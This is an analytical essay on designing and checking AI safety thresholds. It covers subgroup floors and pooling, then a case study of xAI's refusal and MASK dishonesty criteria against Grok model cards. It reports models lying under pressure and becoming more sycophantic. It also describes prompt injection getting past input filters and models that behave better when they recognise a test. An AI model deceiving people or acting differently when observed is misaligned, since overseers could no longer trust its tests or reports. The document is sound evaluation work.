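The guarantee no longer holds if developers can retest only the categories their systems failed. A system at 97 percent will typically fail about four of the 12 categories under the 16-failure rule, and its developer may want to retest only those four. But a category whose true rate is exactly 95 percent has about a 3 percent chance of passing a single test and more than a 10 percent chance of passing at least once in four tries. Testers who allow retests should set the number of retests in advance and use a stricter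 failure limit for each.

### Other ways to protect subgroups

Setting the same floor for every category is only one option. The table applies several rules to three invented systems. Weapons is the weak category in the first system and one of the strong categories in the third.

| Rule | One category at 85%, 11 at 99% | All 12 at 94% | Five at 90%, seven at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of at least 95% | Pass (97.8%) | Fail (94%) | Pass (95.25%) |
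| At least 90% in every category | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| At least 99% for weapons, 90% elsewhere | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted average of at least 95%, with weapons counted ten times | Fail (92.3%) | Fail (94%) | Pass (96.9%) |
| Gap of at most 5 points | Fail (14) | Pass (0) | Fail (9) |
| Rank by worst category | Third | First | Second |

No system passes every rule, and the system with the best worst category fails the overall bar.

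#### Stricter floors for graver hazards

A tiered rule sets higher floors where a single harmful answer could do the most damage. Vidgen and colleagues considered fixed cut-offs for version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and expected that they would have to differ between hazards, because some, such as creating child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk.

Suppose the example system's testers set a floor of 99 percent for three grave categories, 95 percent for five serious ones and 90 percent for the other four. A system that just met every floor would refuse 94.3 percent overall, so the 95 percent overall bar would still require slightly more than the floors do.

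Tiers protect against rare but severe harm. They permit more failures in the lenient categories, which can add up to more total harm if those requests are much more common. A high floor is also hard to demonstrate. A system tested on 500 prompts in a category can fail at most one if the test is to show a rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, and a system with a true rate of 99.5 percent would pass that test only about 29 percent of the time. The grave categories therefore need the most prompts.

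A developer could game the tiers by sorting difficult prompts into a lenient category, but misclassification can also happen unintentionally. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's category grades are based on the assumption that a harmful response belongs to the same hazard category as its prompt. For example, if a prompt about defamation produced an answer that helps with a crime, the failure would count only under defamation. They suggest that a later version could classify the response instead.

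#### Severity-weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each category's violation rate by a number that represents how bad a failure is:

*weighted violation rate = (s₁ × v₁ + … + sₖ × vₖ) ÷ (s₁ + … + sₖ)*

Here v is the violation rate, s is the severity weight, and the categories are equal in size. If the weights also reflect how common each kind of request is, the result tracks total harm.

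Suppose the weapons category has a weight of 10 and each of the other 11 categories has a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 21. Under an overall ceiling of 5 percent, the violation rate for weapons can't exceed 10.5 percent, compared with 60 percent under an unweighted average. But each of the other categories has less than 5 percent of the total weight, so the system could answer every harmful request about privacy, for instance, and still pass if it had no other failures.

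Improvements in minor categories can also offset a decline in a serious one. If violations rise from 2 to 6 percent for weapons and fall from 5 to 1 percent in the other categories, the weighted rate improves slightly, from 3.6 to 3.4 percent. This weighting treats a weapons failure as ten times as bad as a failure in another category. If it is actually a thousand times as bad, the change does far more harm than good. The FDA gives a similar warning about trials that combine outcomes of different importance, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one measure. The combined result can look favourable even if the drug makes the most important outcome worse.

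A developer can game this rule by concentrating on the categories that are easiest to improve, or by arguing for favorable weights after seeing the results. The testers therefore have to set the weights before the test. A minimum score for each category would prevent the complete failure described above.

#### Worst-subgroup scoring

Worst-subgroup scoring reports only the lowest subgroup rate. It comes from research on image and text classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to expose models that relied on misleading cues. They placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the usual way was right 97.3 percent of the time on average but only 60 percent in its worst group.

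They then trained models to do as well as possible on the worst group instead of on average. This helped little until they also limited how closely the models could fit the training data. With a strong limit, accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6 percent, while average accuracy fell slightly to 96.6 percent.

Requiring a minimum worst-subgroup score is the same as setting an equal floor for every subgroup. Using the worst-subgroup score to rank systems or choose between versions has a different effect. A system at 90 percent in every category would rank above one at 89 percent in one category and 99 percent in the rest, even though it would give more than five times as many harmful answers on the test. The lowest score also tends to fall by chance as the number of subgroups grows, so testers can't compare the lowest of 12 scores with the lowest of 50.

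Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark used a form of this rule, in which the overall grade was the lowest of the seven hazard grades. Vidgen and colleagues chose it to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. The choice mattered because the categories were unequal in size. Hate had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, while suicide and self-harm had 1,810, about 4 percent. With a single pass mark of 95 percent across all prompts, a system could have given a harmful answer to every prompt about suicide and self-harm and still passed.

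The simplest way to game the rule is to merge a weak subgroup with a strong one. A developer could also improve performance only on the kinds of prompt the test uses for that subgroup. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows that a good subgroup score can fall sharply when the subgroup's makeup changes. On the original bird images, an existing method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method. When the researchers changed which species appeared in the smallest group, PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7 percent. Similarly, a good refusal rate on Burmese prompts about fraud would be weak evidence about Burmese prompts on other subjects.

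#### Limits on the gap

A gap limit restricts the difference between the best and worst subgroup scores, but it allows a system to perform equally badly for every subgroup. For example, a system that refuses only 70 percent of harmful requests in every language has a gap of zero.

A developer could even meet the limit on the gap by making the system worse. If the system refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in English and 91 percent in Burmese, the gap is 8 points. Lowering the English rate to 95 percent would bring the gap under a 5-point limit without improving the Burmese rate.

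The gap is more useful as a diagnostic beside other measures, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025). In an experiment with six groups defined by race and income, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 55 percent, a worst-group accuracy of 8 percent and a gap of more than 90 points. The paper's method raised the average to 71.5 percent and the worst group to 61.3 percent, and narrowed the gap to 19.3 points. The smaller gap alone would not show that the model was still wrong in almost four in ten cases for the worst group.

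A gap limit must also allow for chance. If 12 categories all have a true rate of 95 percent, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest measured rates with 500 prompts per category, and about 10 points with 50.

#### Partial pooling for small groups

Some subgroups are too small for any of these rules to work well. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the people most at risk.

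Partial pooling keeps the small group but adjusts its estimate using results from related groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute, apply it to AI tests, including ones with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. A low score on one reasoning benchmark, for example, lowers the estimate for another. A simple version for violation rates is:

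*estimate = (x + K × overall rate) ÷ (n + K)*

Here x is the number of failures in the subgroup's n prompts. K sets how strongly the other groups influence the estimate, and it should be smaller when the groups differ more.

Suppose a language has 20 prompts and four failures, an observed refusal rate of 80 percent. If the overall violation rate is 5 percent and K is 60, the language's estimated violation rate is (4 + 0.05 × 60) ÷ (20 + 60), or 8.75 percent. Its estimated refusal rate is therefore 91.25 percent, above the 90 percent floor. With 500 prompts and 100 failures, the estimate would be 81.6 percent, because the language's own results count for more relative to the overall rate when the sample is larger.

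Whether pooling improves the estimate depends on whether the language really is like the others. The table compares the typical error, measured as the root mean square, with 20 prompts and K at 60:

| True refusal rate in the language | Own prompts only | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, like the others | 4.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 8.9 points | 11.5 points |

Pooling makes subgroup estimates more stable but pulls them towards the overall rate. Herlihy and colleagues found that their method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. However, a safety floor is meant to catch unusual groups, and pooling can make the estimates for those groups worse.

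It also gives developers a reason to test a weak language as little as possible, because a smaller sample moves the estimate closer to the overall rate. Requiring a minimum number of prompts would help prevent this. So would basing the decision on the uncertainty of the estimate, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend for results close to a threshold. In the 20-prompt example, the probability that the true refusal rate is above 90 percent is only about 69 percent, so the language would fail a rule that required a probability of 95 percent.

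That probability still depends on K. The estimated refusal rate is 85 percent when K is 10 and 92.5 percent when K is 100. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a range of starting assumptions instead of one. Testers using this approach could require a subgroup to meet the floor under every assumption in the range.

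### Subgroups nobody listed

All these rules depend on a list of subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues had to define their groups before training, using what they already knew about the misleading cues. For example, a floor for each hazard category does not protect people who write in slang if nobody recorded which prompts contain slang.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that AILuminate leaves out some hazards, such as bias, and some kinds of user, such as expert attackers. Publishing the list of hazards it covers also tempts developers to train for them, so MLCommons discourages developers from analysing the listed topics and tuning a system to refuse questions about them. Breaking the benchmark's rules can lead to a permanent ban.

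Testers can look for missing subgroups by sorting the failures in new ways, such as by dialect, prompt length or the user's stated profession. However, if they check 200 subgroups in a uniformly safe system, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, about ten will look weak by chance. They should confirm any suspected weakness with fresh prompts before adding the subgroup to the list. They could also keep some subgroups secret until after the test, so that the developer can't prepare for them specifically.

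### Combinations of subgroups

A system can meet the floor for every language and every hazard category but fail in a particular combination of the two. If the example system's 500 prompts in each category are spread evenly over six languages, it could give harmful answers to 60 percent of the weapons prompts in Burmese and still meet a 90 percent floor for both weapons and Burmese.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve hazards, six languages and three attack conditions (no attack, a text jailbreak and an image jailbreak) make 216 combinations. The example system's 6,000 prompts would provide about 28 for each. Even with no failures, that is one prompt too few to show a refusal rate of 90 percent. Testing each combination with 500 prompts would take 108,000 prompts.

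More prompts would not prevent false rejections. If the testers used 59 prompts per combination and allowed no failures, they would need 12,744 prompts in total. A system that refused 99.9 percent of harmful requests would average about 13 failures and almost never pass.

The same limits apply to large benchmarks. MLCommons has 1,000 confidential prompts for each hazard in each language, and dividing those among ten attack techniques would leave 100 for each combination of hazard, language and technique. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions of AILuminate could also grade by user type and jailbreak technique, because grouping responses by several characteristics could give more detail about a system.

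The method of Herlihy and colleagues partly solves this problem by estimating the effect of each characteristic from all the groups that share it. Results for Burmese prompts and for weapons prompts would both inform the estimate for Burmese weapons prompts. The model also includes terms for specific combinations, but it discounts them unless the data support them. A weakness in only one combination could therefore go unnoticed if that combination had few prompts.

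A practical compromise is to set a separate floor for each hazard, language and attack condition, and add floors for a few combinations where failure would be especially serious. Testers could then use enough prompts for those combinations to get a reliable result, and use pooled estimates to decide which other combinations to examine.

### A minimum for each group or the least total harm

Floors also raise an ethical question, because meeting them can increase total harm. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, 900 in English and 100 in a less common language, and the developer has two versions of the system:

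| | English refusal rate | Other language's refusal rate | Overall refusal rate | Harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 98% | 85% | 96.7% | 33 |
| Version 2 | 96% | 92% | 95.6% | 44 |

Version 1 gives fewer harmful answers but fails a 90 percent floor that version 2 passes. If the answers are equally harmful, someone who cares only about total harm would choose version 1 and would see the floor as forcing the developer to accept 11 more harmful answers a day.

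The case for the floor is that protecting one group doesn't make up for harm to another. If fraudsters who write in the less common language mostly target people who speak it, those people gain nothing from better refusals in English. They also aren't responsible for the shortage of training data in their language.

This argument works better for languages than for hazard categories. Speakers of each language can claim equal protection, but hazard categories such as privacy and fraud are kinds of harm that could mostly affect the same people. The main reason to set a floor for each hazard category is therefore that the developer may have misjudged how common or severe that category is, and a floor limits the harm from that mistake.

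The floor can also reduce total harm, because attackers who can easily translate their requests may switch to the weaker language. If about 120 of the 900 English requests moved to the other language, the two versions would give about the same number of harmful answers. If 300 moved, version 1 would give 72 harmful answers a day and version 2 would give 56.

The conflict disappears if the developer can improve the weak group without making the others much worse. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs from 41.1 to 88.3 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.8 to 91.8 percent. Aziz and colleagues closed about half the refusal gap between high-resource and low-resource languages with a small adjustment for each language. A floor is easiest to defend when such improvements are possible, because it gives the developer a reason to make them.

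Even then, a floor meant to protect a group can harm it. The developer could meet the floor in Yoruba by refusing most Yoruba requests, including harmless ones, or could drop Yoruba from its supported languages so that nobody tests it. To protect Yoruba speakers, the targets would have to require useful answers as well as refusals, which means setting a separate over-refusal ceiling for each language. Testers would also have to keep testing any language in which the system responds, even if the developer doesn't list it as supported.

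## What a threshold must state before it can be shown to have been missed

A developer that releases a system because it passed its overall bar and subgroup floors is claiming both that the system met these thresholds and that a system that meets them poses an acceptable risk. Either claim can be false while the other is true, and different evidence counts against each.

### Two claims behind a pass mark

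Suppose the developer of the example system reports that it refused 96 percent of harmful requests. That claim concerns one test under particular conditions. An outsider could refute it by repeating the test and getting 93 percent, by showing that the judge overlooked many violations, or by showing that the developer tested the system with a filter that users don't get.

The claim that the risk is acceptable is about what happens in use. Criminals might use the system to defraud hundreds of people, or a researcher might publish a jailbreak that works nearly every time. An estimate of traffic and severity might show that the permitted 5 percent violation rate would cause more harm than the harm budget allows. The reported 96 percent could still be accurate in all three cases.

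| | "The system met the bar" | "Meeting the bar means acceptable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on** | One test under stated conditions | Traffic, severity, attackers and other safeguards |
| **Evidence against it** | A repeat of the test that falls below the bar, a faulty judge, or a different configuration | Serious incidents, reliable attacks, or expected harm above the budget |
| **Does not refute it** | A harmful answer after release, since a 95 percent bar permits some | Another system's failure to meet the bar |

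A developer whose system misses the bar may argue that the system is safe enough anyway. The developer may be right, but it has then replaced the bar with its own judgement about risk, and any claim that the system met the bar is still false.

### What the bar must specify

A statement such as "refuses at least 95 percent of harmful requests" leaves out most of what an outsider would need to refute the first claim. The table lists eight details, with invented entries for the example system.

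| Detail | Entry for the example system | Dispute it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test set and version | Version 3, with 6,000 confidential prompts | Whether the developer swapped hard prompts for easy ones |
| Configuration | The release version with its system prompt and filters, tested without attacks and again under ten listed jailbreaks, with the bar applied to each condition | Whether a failure without the filters or under attack counts |
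| Judge | A named model with fixed instructions, checked against human labels | Whether a partial answer is a refusal |
| Subgroups | The 12 hazard categories, each with a 90 percent floor | Whether a weak category matters if the total passes |
| Decision rule | The lower confidence bound must reach the bar, unscored responses count as failures, and the developer may retest once | Whether a result close to the bar is a pass |
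| Date fixed | 1 March, before anyone tested the system | Whether the developer chose the bar to fit the result |
| Tester | An outside laboratory with access to the release version | Whether the developer tested the system it released |
| Consequence of failure | No release until a new version passes, unless the developer publishes an exception with reasons | Whether the bar was a condition or only an aim |

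The prompts can stay private. The outside laboratory could keep them, and the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The hash can show that the prompts stayed the same without revealing them.

A bar with missing details can still be useful. If a system answers half of all harmful requests under every plausible reading of a 95 percent refusal bar, the system has clearly missed the bar. The details matter most when the result is close to the bar or changes with the test conditions.

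### xAI's two criteria

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, is a useful case because it published numbers and then results to compare with them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries;
- a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty under pressure.

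The first criterion is close to the example system's refusal bar, since a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 requests withholds an answer from more than 95 percent of them. The queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio. xAI restricts help with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, including planning, getting round controls on supplies, and laboratory methods. The benchmark also contains harmless queries, but xAI set no limit on how many of those a model could refuse.

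xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, repeated both criteria. In August, xAI had planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. The December document repeated that plan too, but added none.

#### How MASK works

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI describes a set of 1,000 questions and a procedure with three steps:

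1. The tester puts the model in a scenario that rewards lying and records its response.
2. In a separate conversation without that pressure, the tester finds out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two.

Suppose the tester tells the model to act as a sales assistant for a vitamin company, and a customer asks whether the pills cure colds. If the model says yes but consistently says no when asked neutrally, it has lied. A model that believed vitamins cure colds would be wrong but not dishonest.

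The dishonesty rate is:

*questions where the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it ÷ all questions*

The denominator includes every question, so the remainder includes evasions and questions on which the model has no consistent belief, as well as honest answers. A model that lied on 45 percent of the questions, evaded 40 percent and answered only 15 percent honestly would still meet xAI's limit.

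xAI used MASK as an indicator of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The connection is loose. MASK measures whether a model will lie to suit a role or an instruction, while the main worry about loss of control is a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own aims. Such a model would have a reason to appear honest in a test. Meeting the limit is therefore weak evidence of safety, and missing it is weak evidence of danger. xAI also gave no reason for accepting lies on almost half of the questions.

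#### What the criteria left open

| Detail | Restricted queries | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Test set and version | Internal benchmark, no version named | Public benchmark, no version named |
| Configuration | Filters and attack conditions not specified | System prompt and tools not specified |
| Judge | Not specified | Not specified, though MASK has its own scoring method |
| Subgroups | None | None |
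| Decision rule | Less than 1 in 20, with no rule for uncertainty | Less than 1 in 2, with no rule for uncertainty |
| Date fixed | 20 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Tester | Not specified | Not specified |
| Consequence of failure | A condition for release, with a possible exception | The same |

The exception is in the August framework's discussion of release decisions, where xAI wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model could conceivably outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark", depending on the type of release. Its example was a model with a high risk of cyber misuse that xAI might give to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. The framework did not require xAI to announce when it made such an exception.

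The model card for Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, has the same date as the framework. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43 percent, so it already met the 50 percent limit, and the limit could only test later models.

### Grok Code Fast 1

The first such test came within a week, when xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a model designed for programming. On 1,000 questions, that is 719 lies, when the limit allowed 499. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 22 points.

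xAI did not mention the limit in the card, but it gave reasons for not being concerned:

- It intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns".
- The model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, meaning abilities that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Together with its safety training, this led xAI to rate the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control as low.

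It also suggested that the model's safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching it to answer any query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

These reasons support the second kind of claim, that the risk was acceptable. They don't change the result, because the criterion applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models or less capable ones. The same card also weakens the argument about intended use, since xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave this as its reason for running nearly all the same safety tests as for Grok 4.

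The focus on coding is not obviously reassuring either, because a coding agent can edit files and run commands, so a false report about what it has done could do more damage than a false statement in a chat. MASK doesn't measure that kind of dishonesty well, but doubting the benchmark for that reason doesn't justify treating the model as safe.

xAI could have relied on the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a benchmark risk. In the card, however, it argued that the risk was low, without weighing it against benefits. The model clearly missed the numerical criterion. Whether its release broke the framework as a whole is harder to establish, because the exception was so broad.

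The card has no result for the other criterion, the limit on restricted queries. It reports an answer rate of 0 percent on a general set of requests for help with serious crimes, including under jailbreaks. That set includes requests for help building chemical and biological weapons, but xAI designed it to test requests with clear criminal intent. A technical question about growing a dangerous virus could be restricted even if it shows no criminal intent, so the 0 percent result does not establish that the model met the limit.

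### Grok 4.1

Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, came much closer to both limits. xAI reported MASK dishonesty rates of 49 percent for the reasoning version and 46 percent for the direct version. Both rates are below 1 in 2, so they meet the criterion as written.

Whether the reasoning version passes depends on what the criterion covers. If it covers only the 1,000 questions in MASK, 49 percent is a pass. If it covers honesty under pressure in general, the questions are a sample, and the upper confidence bound on the dishonesty rate is about 51.6 percent. A rule that applied the threshold to the upper bound would allow at most 473 lies, so the reasoning version would fail and the direct version would pass. xAI did not specify whether the criterion covers only the MASK questions or honesty in general.

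#### Which miss rate counts

It is harder to tell whether Grok 4.1 met the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted queries. Its input filter missed 3 percent of direct biology requests and no direct chemistry requests, but under prompt injection it missed 20 percent of biology requests and 12 percent of chemistry requests. The direct rates are below the limit, while the rates under prompt injection are four times the limit for biology and more than twice the limit for chemistry. Because the framework did not say whether the limit applied under attack, these results could be cited as either a pass or a failure.

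Neither pair is exactly what the criterion measures. A request that gets past the filter still reaches the model, which may refuse it. If the two safeguards work in sequence, the answer rate is:

*answer rate = share the filter misses × share of those requests the model answers*

If the filter misses 20 percent of biology requests, the model would have to refuse more than three quarters of those that get through to keep the whole system below 5 percent. For chemistry, it would have to refuse more than 58 percent. xAI did not report how often the model refused requests that got past the filter, so the filter's results under attack raise serious doubt about whether the system met the criterion but don't prove that it failed.

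A critic also could not use Grok 4.1's 7 percent answer rate on ordinary harmful requests to show that the threshold was missed. That rate is above 1 in 20, but it comes from the general refusal set, not from restricted biology and chemistry queries. The set's languages also matter, because xAI found that it had scored earlier models only on the English prompts.

Measures without a limit could get worse with no consequence. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, Grok 4's rate was 7 percent, while the two versions of Grok 4.1 had rates of 19 and 23 percent. xAI had named sycophancy as a possible contributor to loss of control but had set no limit for it, so the higher rates did not count as a missed threshold.

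### How the numbers disappeared

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, came out while the December criteria were the latest that xAI had published. It gives a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on a "modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. The comparison figure for Grok 4 is 43 percent, the same as in the Grok 4.1 card. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score or xAI compared results from two versions of the test.

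The card has no MASK result for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together. xAI explained that the benchmark replaces the system prompt, which interferes with each copy's instructions. That is a sensible reason not to run the test, but it means one of the two released configurations has no result for a criterion meant to govern release.

The Grok 4.20 card also lacks the filter's miss rates. xAI wrote only that the filter "refuses almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge. It used the same phrase for Grok 4.1 to describe miss rates of 3 and 0 percent. Readers can't tell from "almost all" whether the miss rate is below 1 in 20, and the phrase doesn't cover attacks.

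xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, has no numeric criterion. xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It mentions risk tiers, thresholds and safety margins without giving their values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The new framework is more demanding in some respects. xAI commits to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, carry out a full assessment at least once a year, and document the results. These estimates could be better evidence that the risk is acceptable than two benchmark scores are. But without a published limit, outsiders have nothing to compare them with. The framework gives no reason for dropping the numerical limits.

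#### The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards

Grok 4.5 was the next major test of the new approach. It launched on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, six days before the date on its model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's dual-use knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", referring to a dangerous-capability threshold.

The Grok 4.5 card doesn't give the threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The model scored 65.5 percent. The Grok Code Fast 1 card had listed human experts at 22.1 percent on the same benchmark, though xAI had used only the text questions. A reader can't tell whether the threshold was 70 percent or 95 percent, or why a score so far above the experts' was still below it.

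SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that the model falls below the "safety thresholds" defined in the framework, but the June framework does not state those thresholds.

Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in two internal sets about biology and chemistry, where Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9 and 96.7 percent. Both models would have met the old limit of 1 in 20 on those sets. On the most severe questions in BioUseBench, another internal set, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 percent, so it would exceed the limit if it answered the rest. Those questions express no malicious intent, but answers to them could help someone develop a weapon, so they may be closer to what xAI once called restricted queries.

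The configuration may explain part of the difference. SpaceXAI ran the biology and chemistry tests in that part of the card without production safeguards unless it stated otherwise, and the filters might have blocked many of the requests the model did not refuse. So the model could have passed or failed the old criterion, depending on which prompts and safeguards counted.

#### A different MASK

The Grok 4.6 card also reports results on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. On this version, the dishonesty rate was 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6.

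The change has a reasonable basis, because many MASK scenarios ask a model to play a part, and an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But the drop from 27 percent for Grok 4.20 to under 1 percent for Grok 4.5 could come from a more honest model, from the new scoring rule, or from both. Scoring one model under both rules would separate these effects. The new rule also gives the judge more discretion, because the judge must now decide whether the model knew it was playing a role.

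A limit set for the old test doesn't suit the new one. If xAI had kept the limit of "less than 1 in 2", Grok 4.6 could have lied roughly 26 times as often as it did and still passed.

### Frameworks at other developers

xAI receives this scrutiny partly because it published two numbers that it could miss. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent, which suggests that large gaps were common.

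Those scores rate written policies, whereas a benchmark result measures a model's behavior. A thorough policy doesn't guarantee that the developer's model will comply with it, and a developer with a poor policy can still release a harmless model. But if a low-scoring policy leaves out the details needed to check a threshold, it is harder to tell whether the model has met it.

### The case for discretion

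A developer could have good reasons to rely on judgement. Benchmarks become outdated, developers can train models to pass them, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A single number also can't suit every use, since a model that would be dangerous if released to the public might be valuable to a few trusted security teams.

These are strong objections to treating a pass as proof of safety, but weaker reasons for having no published bar. A developer could publish a minimum score and still use its judgement to withhold a system that passed. It would then need to make a public exception only if it released a system that failed.

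#### When a benchmark becomes outdated

In both 2025 frameworks, xAI reserved the right to change its benchmarks as better ones appeared. That is sensible, since a test that every model passes easily no longer distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. A flawed scoring rule also needs correcting, whether that raises or lowers scores.

A developer can change a test openly by dating each revision. It can publish the same model's results on the old and new versions, explain the change, and set a new limit before testing the next model. Suppose a model's dishonesty rate is 40 percent under the old scoring rule and 5 percent under the new one. Readers would know that 35 points of any later improvement came from the change in scoring, and that a limit of 50 percent had become far too lenient.

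Revisions to a model card can easily confuse readers. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card gave the model 85.3 percent on DeepSearchQA, a test of research using web searches. SpaceXAI changed this to 38.4 percent in a revision dated 20 July, which is also the model's score on RelBench, an unrelated benchmark. The lower figure was probably a copying error, since the later Grok 4.6 card returned to 85.3 percent. The same mistake in a safety result could make a model wrongly appear to pass or fail.

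The July revision opens without a list of changes. The revised Grok 4.6 card improves on this by including one, dated 17 August. It lists SpaceXAI's correction to the MASK result, among others, but omits the earlier figure. A changelog for an acceptance threshold would need both the old and new values so that readers could see whether the correction moved a result across the threshold.

#### When developers train for the test

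A fixed target tempts a developer to improve the score by the easiest route. On MASK, a model that lies on 600 of 1,000 questions could bring its lying rate below 1 in 2 by evading 101 of those 600 instead, without answering any more questions honestly. On a refusal test, a developer could train on close copies of the prompts and leave the system just as weak against new ones.

It is legitimate to train a model for the property a threshold measures. xAI reported that training Grok 4.1 to be honest reduced its rate of lying, which is what an honesty limit should encourage. But it is hard to tell a general improvement from one that applies only to familiar questions.

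Held-out prompts can help testers detect whether a developer has fitted a system to the published ones. Suppose testers publish 500 harmful prompts and keep another 500 of the same kinds secret. If the system refuses 97 percent of the published prompts and 91 percent of the secret ones, the 6-point gap is about four times its standard error. The developer has probably fitted the system to the published set, and the testers should apply the bar to the secret set. They would have to replace the secret prompts from time to time, because repeated testing gives the developer information about them.

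Even without a published threshold, a company that wants a favourable system card can train for the benchmarks it reports or choose benchmarks on which its model does well. A fixed list of benchmarks at least stops it from choosing which ones to report.

#### When models recognise a test

xAI warned in August 2025 that a model might change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it could tell that it was in a test. This could invalidate a pass. Suppose a system refuses 98 percent of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 85 percent when it doesn't, and it recognises 90 percent of the test prompts. Its measured refusal rate will be 96.7 percent, which passes a 95 percent bar. If it never mistakes real users for testers, its refusal rate in use will be 85 percent.

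Measured dishonesty can also be too high, because a model that recognises a MASK scenario as fiction may treat it as role-play and say things it would never tell a real customer. MASK-Rectified addresses that possibility but not the more dangerous one, in which a model behaves better because it detects that it is being observed.

xAI tried to measure how often this happens. In automated tests of Grok 4.20's behaviour under pressure, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9 percent of cases. xAI acknowledged that the model could have recognised other tests without mentioning it, so 9 percent is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The figure also comes from elaborate scenarios, and it could be quite different for short harmful requests.

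Testers could reduce the problem by using more realistic prompts, based on requests from real users with personal details removed. They could also compare the results with a sample of actual traffic. If the refusal rate is much lower in traffic, the test result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use, even if the testers followed every part of the specification. Discretion alone doesn't solve this problem, because a developer's overall judgement relies on many of the same tests.

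#### Outside testers

Outside testers reduce the developer's control over the result, but only if they test the model that is released. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals and look for deceptive behaviour. Further training could have made the released model better or worse than that version. The model card does not name the evaluators or give their results.

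Outside evaluators received a version of Grok 4.6 without the usual restrictions, and SpaceXAI reports that they confirmed the company's findings about the model's cyber abilities. That version is suitable for testing dangerous capabilities, but testing it can't show how often the released system refuses harmful requests.

The specification therefore has to state who the testers are and what access they have. It should also state that they can publish a failure without the developer's approval. Otherwise, readers may hear from outside testers only when the results are favourable.

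#### Exceptions with reasons

Some releases will justify an exception. The developer can then publish the limit, the result, the reasons for releasing the model anyway, any restrictions on use, and the date of the next test. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI published the result and its reasons. It could also have stated the 50 percent limit and supported its argument about coding by offering the model only in coding tools.

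Readers could then disagree with the decision without first working out whether the model had missed the bar. They could also count the exceptions. If a developer made an exception for every second release, the bar would no longer be a condition for release, however high it was set.
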